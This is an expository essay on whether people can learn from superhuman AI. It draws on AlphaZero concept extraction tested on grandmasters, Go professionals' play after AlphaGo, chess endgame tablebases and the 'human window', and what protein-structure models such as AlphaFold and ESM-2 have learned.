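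Suppose a layer had only three activations. After one move, their values in the chosen line minus those in the rejected line are 2, 0 and −3. After the next move, the differences are 2, 1 and 3. If the weighted sum of the differences must be at least 1 after each move, the best weights are 0.5, 0 and 0. The first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, while the third is lower after the first move and higher after the second.

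Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality for plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off a few moves later. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them might be arbitrary.

A single line of play places far fewer conditions on the weights than the layer has activations, so some set of weights will separate almost any two lines. Many of these sets will be meaningless outside the position they came from, and the method depends on filtering them out.

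### Filtering for what is teachable and new

To favour advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues selected positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the network, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. For each candidate concept, they then collected "prototypes", which were other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfied the same inequalities.

Their first filter tested whether a student network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. This requirement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For each remaining concept, the researchers trained the student on some of the prototypes, adjusting its move probabilities towards the finished network's, and tested it on the rest.

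After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students agreed with the finished network as often as versions of AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Even when tested on random positions, the students trained on a concept's prototypes did better than those trained on random positions. They had therefore learned something general about strong play from the prototypes, in addition to anything specific to the concept.

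The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, then the same number from AlphaZero's games, and calculated the rank of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary. If one activation is always twice another, the two count as one. In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5 per cent more. AlphaZero's positions were no more varied than the grandmasters', since the ranks at the network's input were 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's.

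Schut and colleagues treat the larger rank as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games do not. This is weak evidence because rank counts trivial directions along with important ones. The network also learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may just make finer distinctions among positions like those it trained on.

They then scored each concept separately by trying to rebuild its weights from k of the directions found in human games, and again from k of the directions found in AlphaZero's:

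novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

The error is the squared distance between the original weights and the best reconstruction. If the error is 0.4 with the human directions and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty is 0.1. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent of the candidates. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both filters.

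This score measures novelty against what grandmasters have played, so a recombined concept can pass the filter as easily as a new one.

### The test on four grandmasters

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last phases and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept.

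According to the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one hour to study the solutions and two hours for the last phase. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Player | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
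| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gave only percentages. It listed the fourth player's second score as 44 per cent, which would be 7 of 16. Neither version links the scores to names, to protect the players' privacy.

### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to bring into play on move 9. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square where it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5. If Black attacks it there by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. White has then in effect given Black a free move, because the position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is already on h6.

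The free move harms Black. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, so that a bishop attacks the queen. White takes the knight, Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. White has given up a queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White still stands better because the black king is vulnerable with Black's pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

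Strong players know that provoking a weakness can help, and they have all seen queen sacrifices. Provoking a weakness so that a queen sacrifice will work four moves later is far less common, especially when the sacrifice doesn't win immediately and White just keeps developing pieces.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this puzzle as using tactical threats for strategic and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. They say players know its elements from other contexts. Their second example of the concept is a quiet queen move on move 21, which prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. They concede that the link between the two examples may not be clear. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

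If their description is right, this is a recombined concept. But the description is too vague to help another player find the next such move, so it fails the definition test. The examples may therefore contain something that existing chess terms don't capture.

### Missing the concept or missing a move

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* offers a simpler explanation of why grandmasters fail such puzzles. A player can know an idea and notice it on the board, but reject it after overlooking one critical move. For example, anyone who stops calculating the queen sacrifice when the queen comes under attack will think the line is bad. The post also gives a more ordinary reason for provoking the pawn move. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights and prepare to advance the f-pawn, with a good position. That advance is less effective with the other pawn on h6.

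An hour with a dozen solutions can't have made a world champion much better at calculating, so better calculation doesn't explain why the scores rose. But the rise may not mean that the players learned new concepts. After seeing one strange solution after another, they may have spent more time on moves they would normally dismiss, and found more of the answers with their usual ability to calculate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for hidden ideas, which should make them less susceptible to such a hint. Results from the student networks partly support this worry, because studying a concept's prototypes also improved their play in random positions.

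The researchers could have tested this with a control. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, so each could also have solved puzzles, before and after their own study, for a concept that only another player had studied. If scores had risen just as much on those puzzles, the players would have learned a general lesson about AlphaZero's style. The extra puzzles would have taken more of the players' time, which already limited each phase to at most four puzzles per concept.

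With so few puzzles, the second set could also have been easier by chance. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did worse on two and scored the same on three. If improvements and declines were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5 per cent of the time. The paper understates the standard error of its average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. It reports 0.12, which would all but rule out chance, but eight improvements, two declines and a total gain of 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3. The average is therefore less than three standard errors above zero.

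The scoring also treats AlphaZero's move as the only correct answer. AlphaZero is much stronger than any of the players, but the concepts came from positions where a version only 75 points weaker preferred a different move, and some of the other moves may be nearly as good. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people also consider an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. A grandmaster could therefore have had a good practical reason for an answer that was marked wrong.

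The players probably learned something that helped them in new positions, but the scores can't show whether they learned several separate concepts or a single habit of taking odd-looking moves seriously.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

Go offers far more data, though from history rather than an experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after both moves, in per cent. The quality of the human move was then

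quality = 100 − (chance after KataGo's move − chance after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 51, the quality of the player's move is 97. Move quality changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

Shin and colleagues also identified the move at which each game first differed from every earlier game in their database. After 2016, players made this move sooner. These novel moves improved by about 1.11 percentage points, while all other moves improved by 0.60. Over a player's 30 moves, a gain of 0.60 per move raises the chance of beating an opponent who has not improved by roughly 18 percentage points.

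Before 2016, novel moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves, and afterwards they were still 0.09 points worse. They had become almost as good as other moves but not better, which is a more modest result than the paper's title suggests, namely that novelty made the players better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the players' improvement.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on chess and Go, describes better evidence that the programs themselves were responsible. In a natural experiment, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it less likely that professional Go was simply getting better at the time. The review also cites evidence that younger players improved considerably more than older ones and that the gains levelled off in less than two years.

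Watching a superhuman program play seems to have taught people very little. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that the gap between human and AI decisions narrowed only slightly after AlphaGo's moves became public. It narrowed much more once open-source programs let players see how a program reached its decisions. Players had also had more time to absorb the new ideas by then, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that the four chess grandmasters might have learned more if they could have tried their own moves and seen AlphaZero's replies. Schut and colleagues propose this as an extension of their study.

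### Principles or memorised moves

A professional who has memorised a program's opening moves will play a better opening without having learned a concept. Shin and colleagues tested whether such memorisation explained the improvement in human play. Quality rose by a similar amount when they counted only the human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, about 60 per cent of the total. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99 per cent of games have reached a sequence new to the database by move 21. Replies improved even when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommended moves, where a memorised sequence would have run out. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the superhuman programs arrived, so that a move copied from those games would no longer count as novel. This hardly changed the rise in the novelty of human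 moves.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players copy whole openings move for move. They do less to rule out memorised local patterns. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner and can reuse them in thousands of games that differ elsewhere on the board. A player who had memorised better corner sequences would play better at move 30 even in a game that nobody had played before. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice could also be memorised, since it may be KataGo's second choice or another program's first.

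Other evidence shows players converging on the moves the programs choose. *Standing on the Shoulders of AI*, a summary of research on 69,974 professional games, reports that players changed their standard patterns and how they first invade each quarter of the board, and that their moves became less diverse. This is compatible with the rise in novelty, because players can abandon old sequences early and all adopt the same new ones.

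A player can match a program's moves without having copied them, though. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. Shin and colleagues' data show that about 40 per cent of professional moves since 1950 matched KataGo's, and most of those moves were played before the program existed. The two figures may come from different stages of the game, but neither measures how much a player has copied.

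Human play had also been getting closer to the programs' play for a long time. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites an analysis of 300 years of human games in which players' moves matched the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often, with a steep increase from 2017. If players were already approaching the program's choices without its help, people could have discovered at least part of its knowledge through ordinary study, and the programs made that discovery happen sooner.

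*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) also found more continuity than radical change in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. When Beheim mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves, no new clusters of openings appeared after AlphaGo. In the early 1930s, by contrast, young Japanese professionals experimented with radically new openings, most of which later disappeared.

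Park Jeong-sang, a South Korean Go commentator, sees a much larger change. In Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026), he says players no longer use some moves that everyone once considered common sense. Both accounts can be right, because the clusters on Beheim's map mostly reflect the first three moves of a game. A new way of invading a corner could therefore spread through professional play without creating a new cluster.

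Some of the change goes beyond corner patterns. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the parts of a position depend on one another, using the spectral radius of a table of these dependencies. The spectral radius would be zero if every part of the board were independent, and it grows as the connections become stronger. Since superhuman programs arrived, professionals have sustained more strongly connected positions, closer to those in games between engines. Memorised corner sequences alone seem unlikely to produce this. But stronger connections don't always mean better play. Among human players in general, the measure falls as rank rises, because beginners create many tangled local fights that stronger players avoid.

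Players are often pessimistic about how much they have understood. *Article* (towforce, 2026), a chess forum post, quotes an MIT Technology Review report in which Lee Sedol compares modern professional Go to copying from an answer key. According to the same report, even leading professionals don't understand all of the programs' moves. *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, an online essay, argues that clicking through a program's best moves gives players an illusion of control, and that they underestimate "just how lost they will be" without the solution in front of them.

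A fairly simple experiment could show how much of the improvement comes from learning principles. Go games could start with stones already scattered across the board, much as Chess960 randomises the starting position of the pieces. Professionals who had trained with programs would play these games against professionals who had not, matched by their strength before the training. Memorised sequences would be of little use, so if the first group still won more often, they would have learned something they could apply to positions they had not studied with a program.

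## Perfect chess endgames that experts cannot explain

Professional Go players who train with KataGo and chess grandmasters who study AlphaZero's concepts can learn a principle only if there is one to learn. A move might instead be right only because every variation after it happens to work out. The best place to look for such moves is in chess endgames with few pieces, because computers have solved them completely. Each solution is an endgame tablebase, a table that gives the result of perfect play and the best moves for every position with those pieces.

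### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase by working backward from the end of the game. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces and marks the ones that are already checkmate. Then it finds the positions that lead to those checkmates, the positions that lead to those positions, and so on.

Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1, and Black has only a king, on b8. If it is White's turn, the rook gives mate on h8, so White wins in one. If the black king is on a8 instead and it is Black's turn, the only legal move is to b8, so Black loses in two, counting each side's turn separately. If the black king is on a8, White's king is on c6 and it is White's turn, White can move the king to b6 and win in three.

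Let d be the number of turns until mate when both sides play perfectly. The program fills in d with three rules:

- checkmate: d = 0
- winning side to move: d = 1 + the smallest d among the lost positions it can give the opponent
- losing side to move: d = 1 + the largest d among the positions it can reach

When no more positions can be numbered, the rest are draws. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can check an entry by trying each legal move and looking up the resulting position. If every entry passes, the table is correct, because each number depends on smaller ones, all the way back to checkmate. A tablebase therefore breaks its results down completely into checkable steps. But the table for rook and knight against two knights has 17,823,400,766 positions with White to move, and a person checking one a minute would need about 34,000 years.

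Programs verify the tables instead, as they do mathematical proofs that nobody has read. Guy Haworth, who studies endgame records at the University of Reading, reports that one large set of tables was verified by code written completely independently of the code that generated it. But even a verified table gives only the moves and the distance to mate, without explaining why, for example, a king should go to e6.

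### Roycroft against the table

For more than a century, endgame books treated two bishops against a knight as a draw. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz described a fortress for the weaker side, with the knight diagonally next to a corner square and the king beside it. In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, computed the full table for this endgame and found that the bishops win from nearly every position. The longest wins take 66 moves to capture the knight, with mate soon after. Thompson compared playing against his tables to "playing chess against God", according to *can we solve chess one day* (2010).

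John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, set out to learn the win. He was a leading authority on endgames and a strong player, though below master strength. In an earlier test on rook against knight, he had played perfectly against a table. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reprints his account of the new experiment, which the computer scientist Donald Michie directed.

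Roycroft began in October 1984 and studied for months with only 12 sample lines from the table. In 1985 he played ten winning positions against it and won eight. His efficiency was 38 per cent, meaning that he took about 2.6 times as many moves as necessary. He divided the longest wins into five phases:

| Phase | What happens | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped bishop or king | about 12 |
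| 2 | White drives Black from the centre, and Black sets up the fortress | about 14 |
| 3 | White forces the black king out, so that Black can't rebuild the fortress in any corner | about 8 |
| 4 | White drives the black king and knight to the edge, near a corner | over 20 |
| 5 | White wins the knight | about 12 |

This decomposition is partial. A player can tell when a bishop is free or when Black has reached the fortress, and can plan for either. The fourth phase also has a goal, but White has little to guide play towards it beyond keeping Black out of the fortress. Roycroft did not find this phase in any textbook and described its "excruciating slowness and mystery". In one position from his study, a good player would advance White's king and gain time by attacking the knight, but the table rates a quiet bishop move to h2 as better.

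For the second part of the experiment, Roycroft had unlimited access to the table. He invented what he called a depthchart, a diagram that shows four of the five pieces and marks each square where the fifth could stand with the number of moves the win would then take. An area of low numbers suggests where the missing piece should go. He had no time to use these charts methodically before the second test of ten positions.

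Roycroft won seven of the ten games and abandoned two. The last game ended after 105 moves, with nine to go, when someone made the wrong move on his board. His efficiency rose to 51 per cent, so he needed about twice the minimum number of moves. Access to every answer made his wins shorter but no more frequent, though ten games by one person are too few to measure the benefit well. Michie and Hayes-Michie conclude that he could not master the whole endgame but had at least partly mastered it.

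The grandmaster David Bronstein had done worse without the table. In Budapest in 1978, he had the two bishops against Jozsef Pinter in a position that he could have won in 54 moves. He was still 40 moves from winning when the game was drawn under the 50-move rule, which applies when nobody has captured anything or moved a pawn for 50 moves. Roycroft compared the game with the table and found that 26 of Bronstein's 49 moves were optimal, against 36 of Pinter's 50. At move 79, Bronstein moved his king to c5 instead of the neighbouring square c4, which increased the distance to the win from 35 moves to 45. Roycroft found it hard to explain why such moves were worse. He thought players lacked one or more vital concepts, which were "waiting to be formed" from the table.

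### Three explanations of one win

Queen against two bishops looked even harder. Its longest win takes 71 moves. Roycroft sent one example to 13 chess masters and endgame specialists and asked them to describe its main features, but only three replied.

One saw no phases in the play, only recurring features such as sudden long moves by the queen. Another divided the win into phases at about moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it at entirely different points. In that account, White frees the king in 10 moves, squeezes Black from both sides for 33, and then drives the black pieces towards a corner for 28, with the queen as the sheepdog and the king as the shepherd.

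The master who wrote the longest reply noticed no manoeuvre that was new to chess, but he could not find a rule for putting them in the right order and suspected that none existed. He thought that people invent phases to understand such a win, and asked whether the phases "are really there". Teachers could still use invented phases if they helped pupils win, even in more moves than the computer needs.

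The disagreement makes it less likely that the win has obvious stages. It is weak evidence on whether the win has stages that are hard to find, because the masters had only a single line of play to work from, while Roycroft had spent months on his endgame.

### Wins of hundreds of moves

In the endgame of rook and knight against two knights, the longest win takes 262 moves. *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (Friedel, 2015) describes how sensitive the result is to the starting position. If the black king stands on a1 instead of b1, the win takes 121 moves. If it stands on a2, b2 or c1, the game is a draw. White often seems to restrict the knights, only to release them for the next 30 or 40 moves.

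Friedel once showed two positions from this endgame to Kasparov and four of his analysts. One position arose from the other after 12 moves by White, each of which was the only move that kept the win. Friedel asked them only which position came first. Kasparov laughed, because neither looked closer to a win.

With seven pieces, the longest mate takes 549 moves, or 1,097 turns. Haworth (2013), in *Haworth's Law*, plots the longest mates for three to seven pieces and finds that their logarithms lie close to a straight line, so each extra piece multiplies the length by a similar factor. The record slightly more than doubled from six pieces to seven. Part of a long mate can be padding, though. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases*, the complicated play in the 549-move line begins only after six moves, when White promotes a pawn to a knight. For eight pieces, Blass (2022) quotes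 a higher figure of 584 moves in *8-piece endgame tablebases*, a forum post.

### The human window

Michie had met the same difficulty in a much simpler endgame, queen against rook. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, Van Emden and Vellino quote his account of a 1977 demonstration in Toronto. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win with the queen against Thompson's table. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence, but neither the program nor its author could supply any. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes similar failures a few years later, including one by the former US champion Walter Browne.

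There are two extreme ways to play such an endgame perfectly. One is to look up every position in the table, which for queen against rook has about four million entries and would fill 10,000 pages at 400 entries per page. A person could use it without any calculation but would learn nothing about why the moves work. The other is to start from the rules of chess and examine every continuation. The rules fit on a few pages and are easy to understand, but the search is too large for a person to carry out.

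Other procedures fall between these extremes and use some memory and some calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of procedures that people can both understand and carry out. A procedure in this range might have a manageable number of rules, each covering a large class of positions, or a series of intermediate goals, each needing a short calculation.

Intermediate goals greatly reduce the number of lines a player must search. If a player considers three moves at every turn, looking 60 turns ahead produces about 4 × 10²⁸ lines, while ten stages of six turns each produce only 7,290. But this works only if the player can recognize the end of each stage and if every route to it brings the win closer. Kasparov's analysts could not tell which of two positions 12 moves apart came first, so they had no such intermediate goals for the 262-move win.

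Michie cared about the human window because people have to supervise machines. One of his examples was a steel mill in the Netherlands in the 1970s, where a computer controlled the rollers and human operators could override it. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they intervened when it was working well, and after they learned to leave it alone, they failed to intervene when it went wrong. Michie wanted programmers to find out whether a task had a human window and, if so, to write programs that worked within it.

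### Making the table shorter

One way to look for the human window is to compress an endgame table into rules. The computer scientist Ross Quinlan did this for simple endgames in the early 1980s, using a program that learned decision trees, which sort positions by a series of questions. His trees were provably correct and up to a hundred times faster than the usual methods. Chess experts found them completely incomprehensible, according to a paper by Stephen Muggleton that Michie and Hayes-Michie reprint. So a description can be far shorter than the table and still fall outside the human window.

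Muggleton had more success with the first phase of Roycroft's endgame, in which White frees a bishop from the corner. He took four yes-or-no questions and six example sequences from Roycroft's description of the play, and added seven more sequences to cover bad moves by Black. His program combined all of this into a small procedure. It begins as follows:

1. If White can safely take the knight, take it.
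2. Otherwise, if the cornered bishop can move, bring it out.
3. Otherwise, if the white king is on the diagonal that leads to the square from which it can free the bishop, move along that diagonal.
4. Otherwise, bring the king closer along a rank or file.

A few more rules deal with checks by the knight. Roycroft found the result intuitively correct, and a beginner could follow it. But Roycroft had supplied the terms, and he could already explain this phase of the endgame. Muggleton had not shown that the method would work for the rest of the endgame.

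Duce, a later program by Muggleton, proposed new terms itself, and experts accepted or rejected them. From 3,196 examples of an endgame with a far-advanced pawn against a rook, it built a set of rules that the experts could understand. The rules had a similar structure to a set that people had designed, but were about ten times as large.

Neural networks compress chess knowledge differently. If a network of AlphaZero's size, with some 20 million stored numbers, played rook and knight against two knights perfectly without search, each number would replace about 900 table entries. That would be strong evidence of regularities in the table, though people might be unable to use them. Without search, existing networks fall well short of perfect play, and even a strong Leela network misses many mates in five.

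Search can find short mates by trying possible moves, but it can't examine every line of a 262-move win. Chess programs avoid this problem by using tablebases. Friedel explains that programs with tablebases installed consult them during the search, so they can also play perfectly in positions with more pieces if they can trade down to a solved endgame. This perfect play comes from the table, so it isn't evidence of how well the program's own network understands the endgame.

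### Whether there is a concept to find

The rules of chess determine everything in a tablebase, so in a sense every tablebase has a short explanation. Saying that some perfect play has no concept behind it must therefore mean that no description of it is both short enough to remember and quick enough to use. Nobody has proved this for any of these endgames, and failing to find a concept can't prove it.

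The tablebase's moves may also make the endgames look less orderly than they are, because it always plays the shortest win, even if a win ten moves longer goes through stages that any club player would recognize. Someone who studies only the shortest lines would never see the easier method. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales (Material)* recounts that the grandmaster Peter Leko, as a boy, failed to win an endgame against the computer, worked out a strategy in bed that night and played it flawlessly the next morning.

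Roycroft's results also support this point. He won most of his games with concepts that were incomplete and often led him to slower moves. This can work with two bishops against a knight because a player who takes twice as long as necessary can still win, at least without the 50-move rule. The 262-move win leaves much less room for error. Eleven of White's first 14 moves are the only ones that win, and from move 125 to move 134 White must find ten such moves in a row. A player whose rule of thumb found the only winning move nine times out of ten would find all of the first eleven about 31 per cent of the time.

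The case for play without usable concepts is therefore strongest for the longest wins, where rough ideas fail and experts see no landmarks. But the evidence there comes from one quick question to Kasparov's team, whereas Roycroft studied for months. Friedel thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever understand the moves, though he allows that decades of intense work might change that. He also recommends practising such endgames against the table, because players improve considerably, though not to perfection, and human opponents don't know the perfect defence either.

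## What protein-structure models have learned

Like a tablebase, which gives the best move without a reason, a protein-structure model gives a protein's shape without explaining it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds and are called residues once linked. Their order largely determines how the chain folds, because the chain settles into an arrangement with low energy. Nobody can find that arrangement by trying every possibility, because even if each of 100 residues could take only three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes.

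The best models predict many of these shapes almost as precisely as laboratories measure them. No person can do this from a sequence, so the models are superhuman. They are superhuman in a slightly different sense from a chess engine, because there was never a human champion at protein folding, only experts using less capable software.

### Predicting structures before their release

In CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, held every two years since 1994, modellers predict structures that laboratories have recently determined but not yet released. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* reports that in 2018 DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted the backbones of the hardest proteins more than 20 per cent more accurately than earlier methods. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 far outperformed both the automatic programs and the entries that combined programs with human judgement,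 and some of its errors were close to those of the experiments. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) published the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

CASP's assessors compare only the finished prediction with the measured structure. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* attributes the models' wide adoption to such tests and to later experiments.

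AlphaFold 2's result is now six years old. At CASP17, the latest structure-prediction contest, a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin won several categories, including single proteins, with a system that runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among their candidates (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). AlphaFold's public database covers more than 200 million proteins (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*), and an open atlas from a newer model, ESMFold2, greatly expands the set of known structures (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Static predictions still don't fully capture how proteins move and flex, or the effects of chemical changes after the chain has formed (*Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences*).

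King observes that deep networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists usually prefer. Researchers disagree about what the protein models use instead.

### Physics, related sequences or memory

The models may have learned some physics. They might roughly estimate the energy of different arrangements of atoms and search for the arrangement with the lowest.

Another explanation is that the models rely on statistics of related sequences. Suppose a large residue at position 20 touches a small one at position 75. If a mutation replaces the small residue with a larger one, the two no longer fit, and the protein may work badly until another mutation replaces the residue at position 20 with a smaller one. Over millions of years, the two positions tend to change together, which biologists call co-evolution. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, find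 positions that vary together and infer that they touch. AlphaFold 2 takes such an alignment as part of its input.

The models might also remember structures that laboratories have already solved, and adapt the closest one.

None of these three accounts requires a new concept, because biologists already know the ideas behind them. But they imply different failures. A model that had learned physics should still work on a protein unlike any other. One that used co-evolution would do poorly on a protein with few known relatives, and one that relied on memory would do poorly when nobody had solved a similar structure.

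### Recognising a good shape

The best evidence for learned physics comes from Roney and Ovchinnikov's *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022). They proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned to score candidate shapes and needs related sequences mainly to find the right region among the enormous number of possible shapes. In chess terms, the learned score would act like a value network, and the related sequences would narrow the search as a policy network does.

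To test this, they gave AlphaFold a sequence without any relatives, along with one candidate structure, or decoy. The decoy went in through an input meant for known structures of similar proteins. They removed the identities of its residues, so that AlphaFold could not simply match the two sequences. They then scored each decoy:

score = predicted local accuracy × predicted overall accuracy × similarity of the decoy to AlphaFold's output

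AlphaFold outputs the first two numbers as measures of confidence. The third accounts for any changes AlphaFold may make to the decoy, since its confidence applies to the changed version.

The test covered 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures, and 0.760 for Rosetta, which uses a hand-designed energy function. AlphaFold also ranked decoys from the 2020 CASP better than any method that had entered that part of the contest. It could recognise good shapes that it could not find by itself. When it received neither related sequences nor a decoy, its predictions had an average similarity to the true structure of 0.408, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the decoys it ranked highest averaged 0.933.

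General knowledge of proteins does not seem to provide this ability. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on structure prediction. The agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures and much worse without it, and they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

An experiment with artificial proteins also supports the idea that related sequences help the search. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes a simulated protein with a fold not seen in nature, so AlphaFold 3 could not have memorized a natural protein with this fold. AlphaFold 3's confidence in its structure was only 41.6 out of 100, but rose to 95.9 when the researchers supplied related sequences from the simulation. Confidence can be high even when a prediction is wrong, so these figures don't show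 that a real protein with this sequence would fold that way.

Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely to mean any score that is best near the true structure. Scoring shapes that are already plausible is much easier than calculating the energy of every possible arrangement, and may require only a good sense of what folded proteins usually look like. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* presents a similar view. It reports evidence that AlphaFold has learned an energy function, but one that probably doesn't resemble the natural one except near the low points.

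### Stored pairs of fragments

ESMFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence alone, without an alignment of related sequences. It builds on ESM-2, a language model that learned to fill in hidden residues in a vast collection of protein sequences. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) argue that ESM-2 has stored statistics of related sequences rather than learned the physics of folding. Its accuracy for a protein depends strongly on how many similar sequences were in its training data, which would be surprising if it had learned how any chain folds.

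Zhang and colleagues also examined 18 shortened versions of natural proteins, which cells produce by leaving out part of the genetic message. One version of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of its helices. ESMFold, AlphaFold 2 and a third model, OmegaFold, all gave the remaining piece nearly the same shape as in the complete protein, within about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre). This shape exposes water-repelling residues that the missing helices cover in the complete protein. The real piece would probably unfold or take another shape, although the researchers had no experimental structures to confirm this.

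To find out what ESM-2 had stored, researchers replaced each residue of a protein with every other kind and recorded how its predictions at all other positions changed. Pairs of positions with strong effects on each other were usually in contact. Of the strongest predicted long-range contacts, 80 per cent were correct, compared with 67 per cent for a standard statistical method that uses an alignment.

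Next, the researchers hid a whole sequence except for two fragments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein. ESM-2 usually did not predict the contact. When the fragments were close together in the sequence, revealing about 16 more residues on each side was enough to restore half of the contacts. Revealing residues at random was only about a third as effective. In one bacterial protein, ESM-2 missed a contact between two helices with 13 neighbouring residues visible on each side and recovered it completely with 14. This looks more like recognising a stored pair of fragments than calculating forces, because there is no obvious reason for a force calculation to change so abruptly.

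A rough calculation makes such storage plausible. There are about 20,000 known protein families. If a typical protein has 256 residues with four contacts each, and ESM-2 stored a number for each of the 400 combinations of residues at every contact, it would need

20,000 × 256 × 4 × 400 / 2 ≈ 4 billion numbers

Dividing by two avoids counting each contact twice. ESM-2 improves little beyond about 3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues think that ESM-2 shares fragments between families, which would reduce the storage needed.

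These results show that ESM-2 can predict contacts without seeing most of the protein, though they don't rule out that it also recognises whole folds. A biologist with an alignment could check any one of these contacts by the same reasoning. ESM-2's advantage is that it has the statistics of thousands of families available at once.

### Molecules that stay in an altered pocket

Newer models such as AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule that binds to it, which matters for designing drugs. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 per cent of molecules to within two ångströms, and 93.2 per cent when given the binding pocket.

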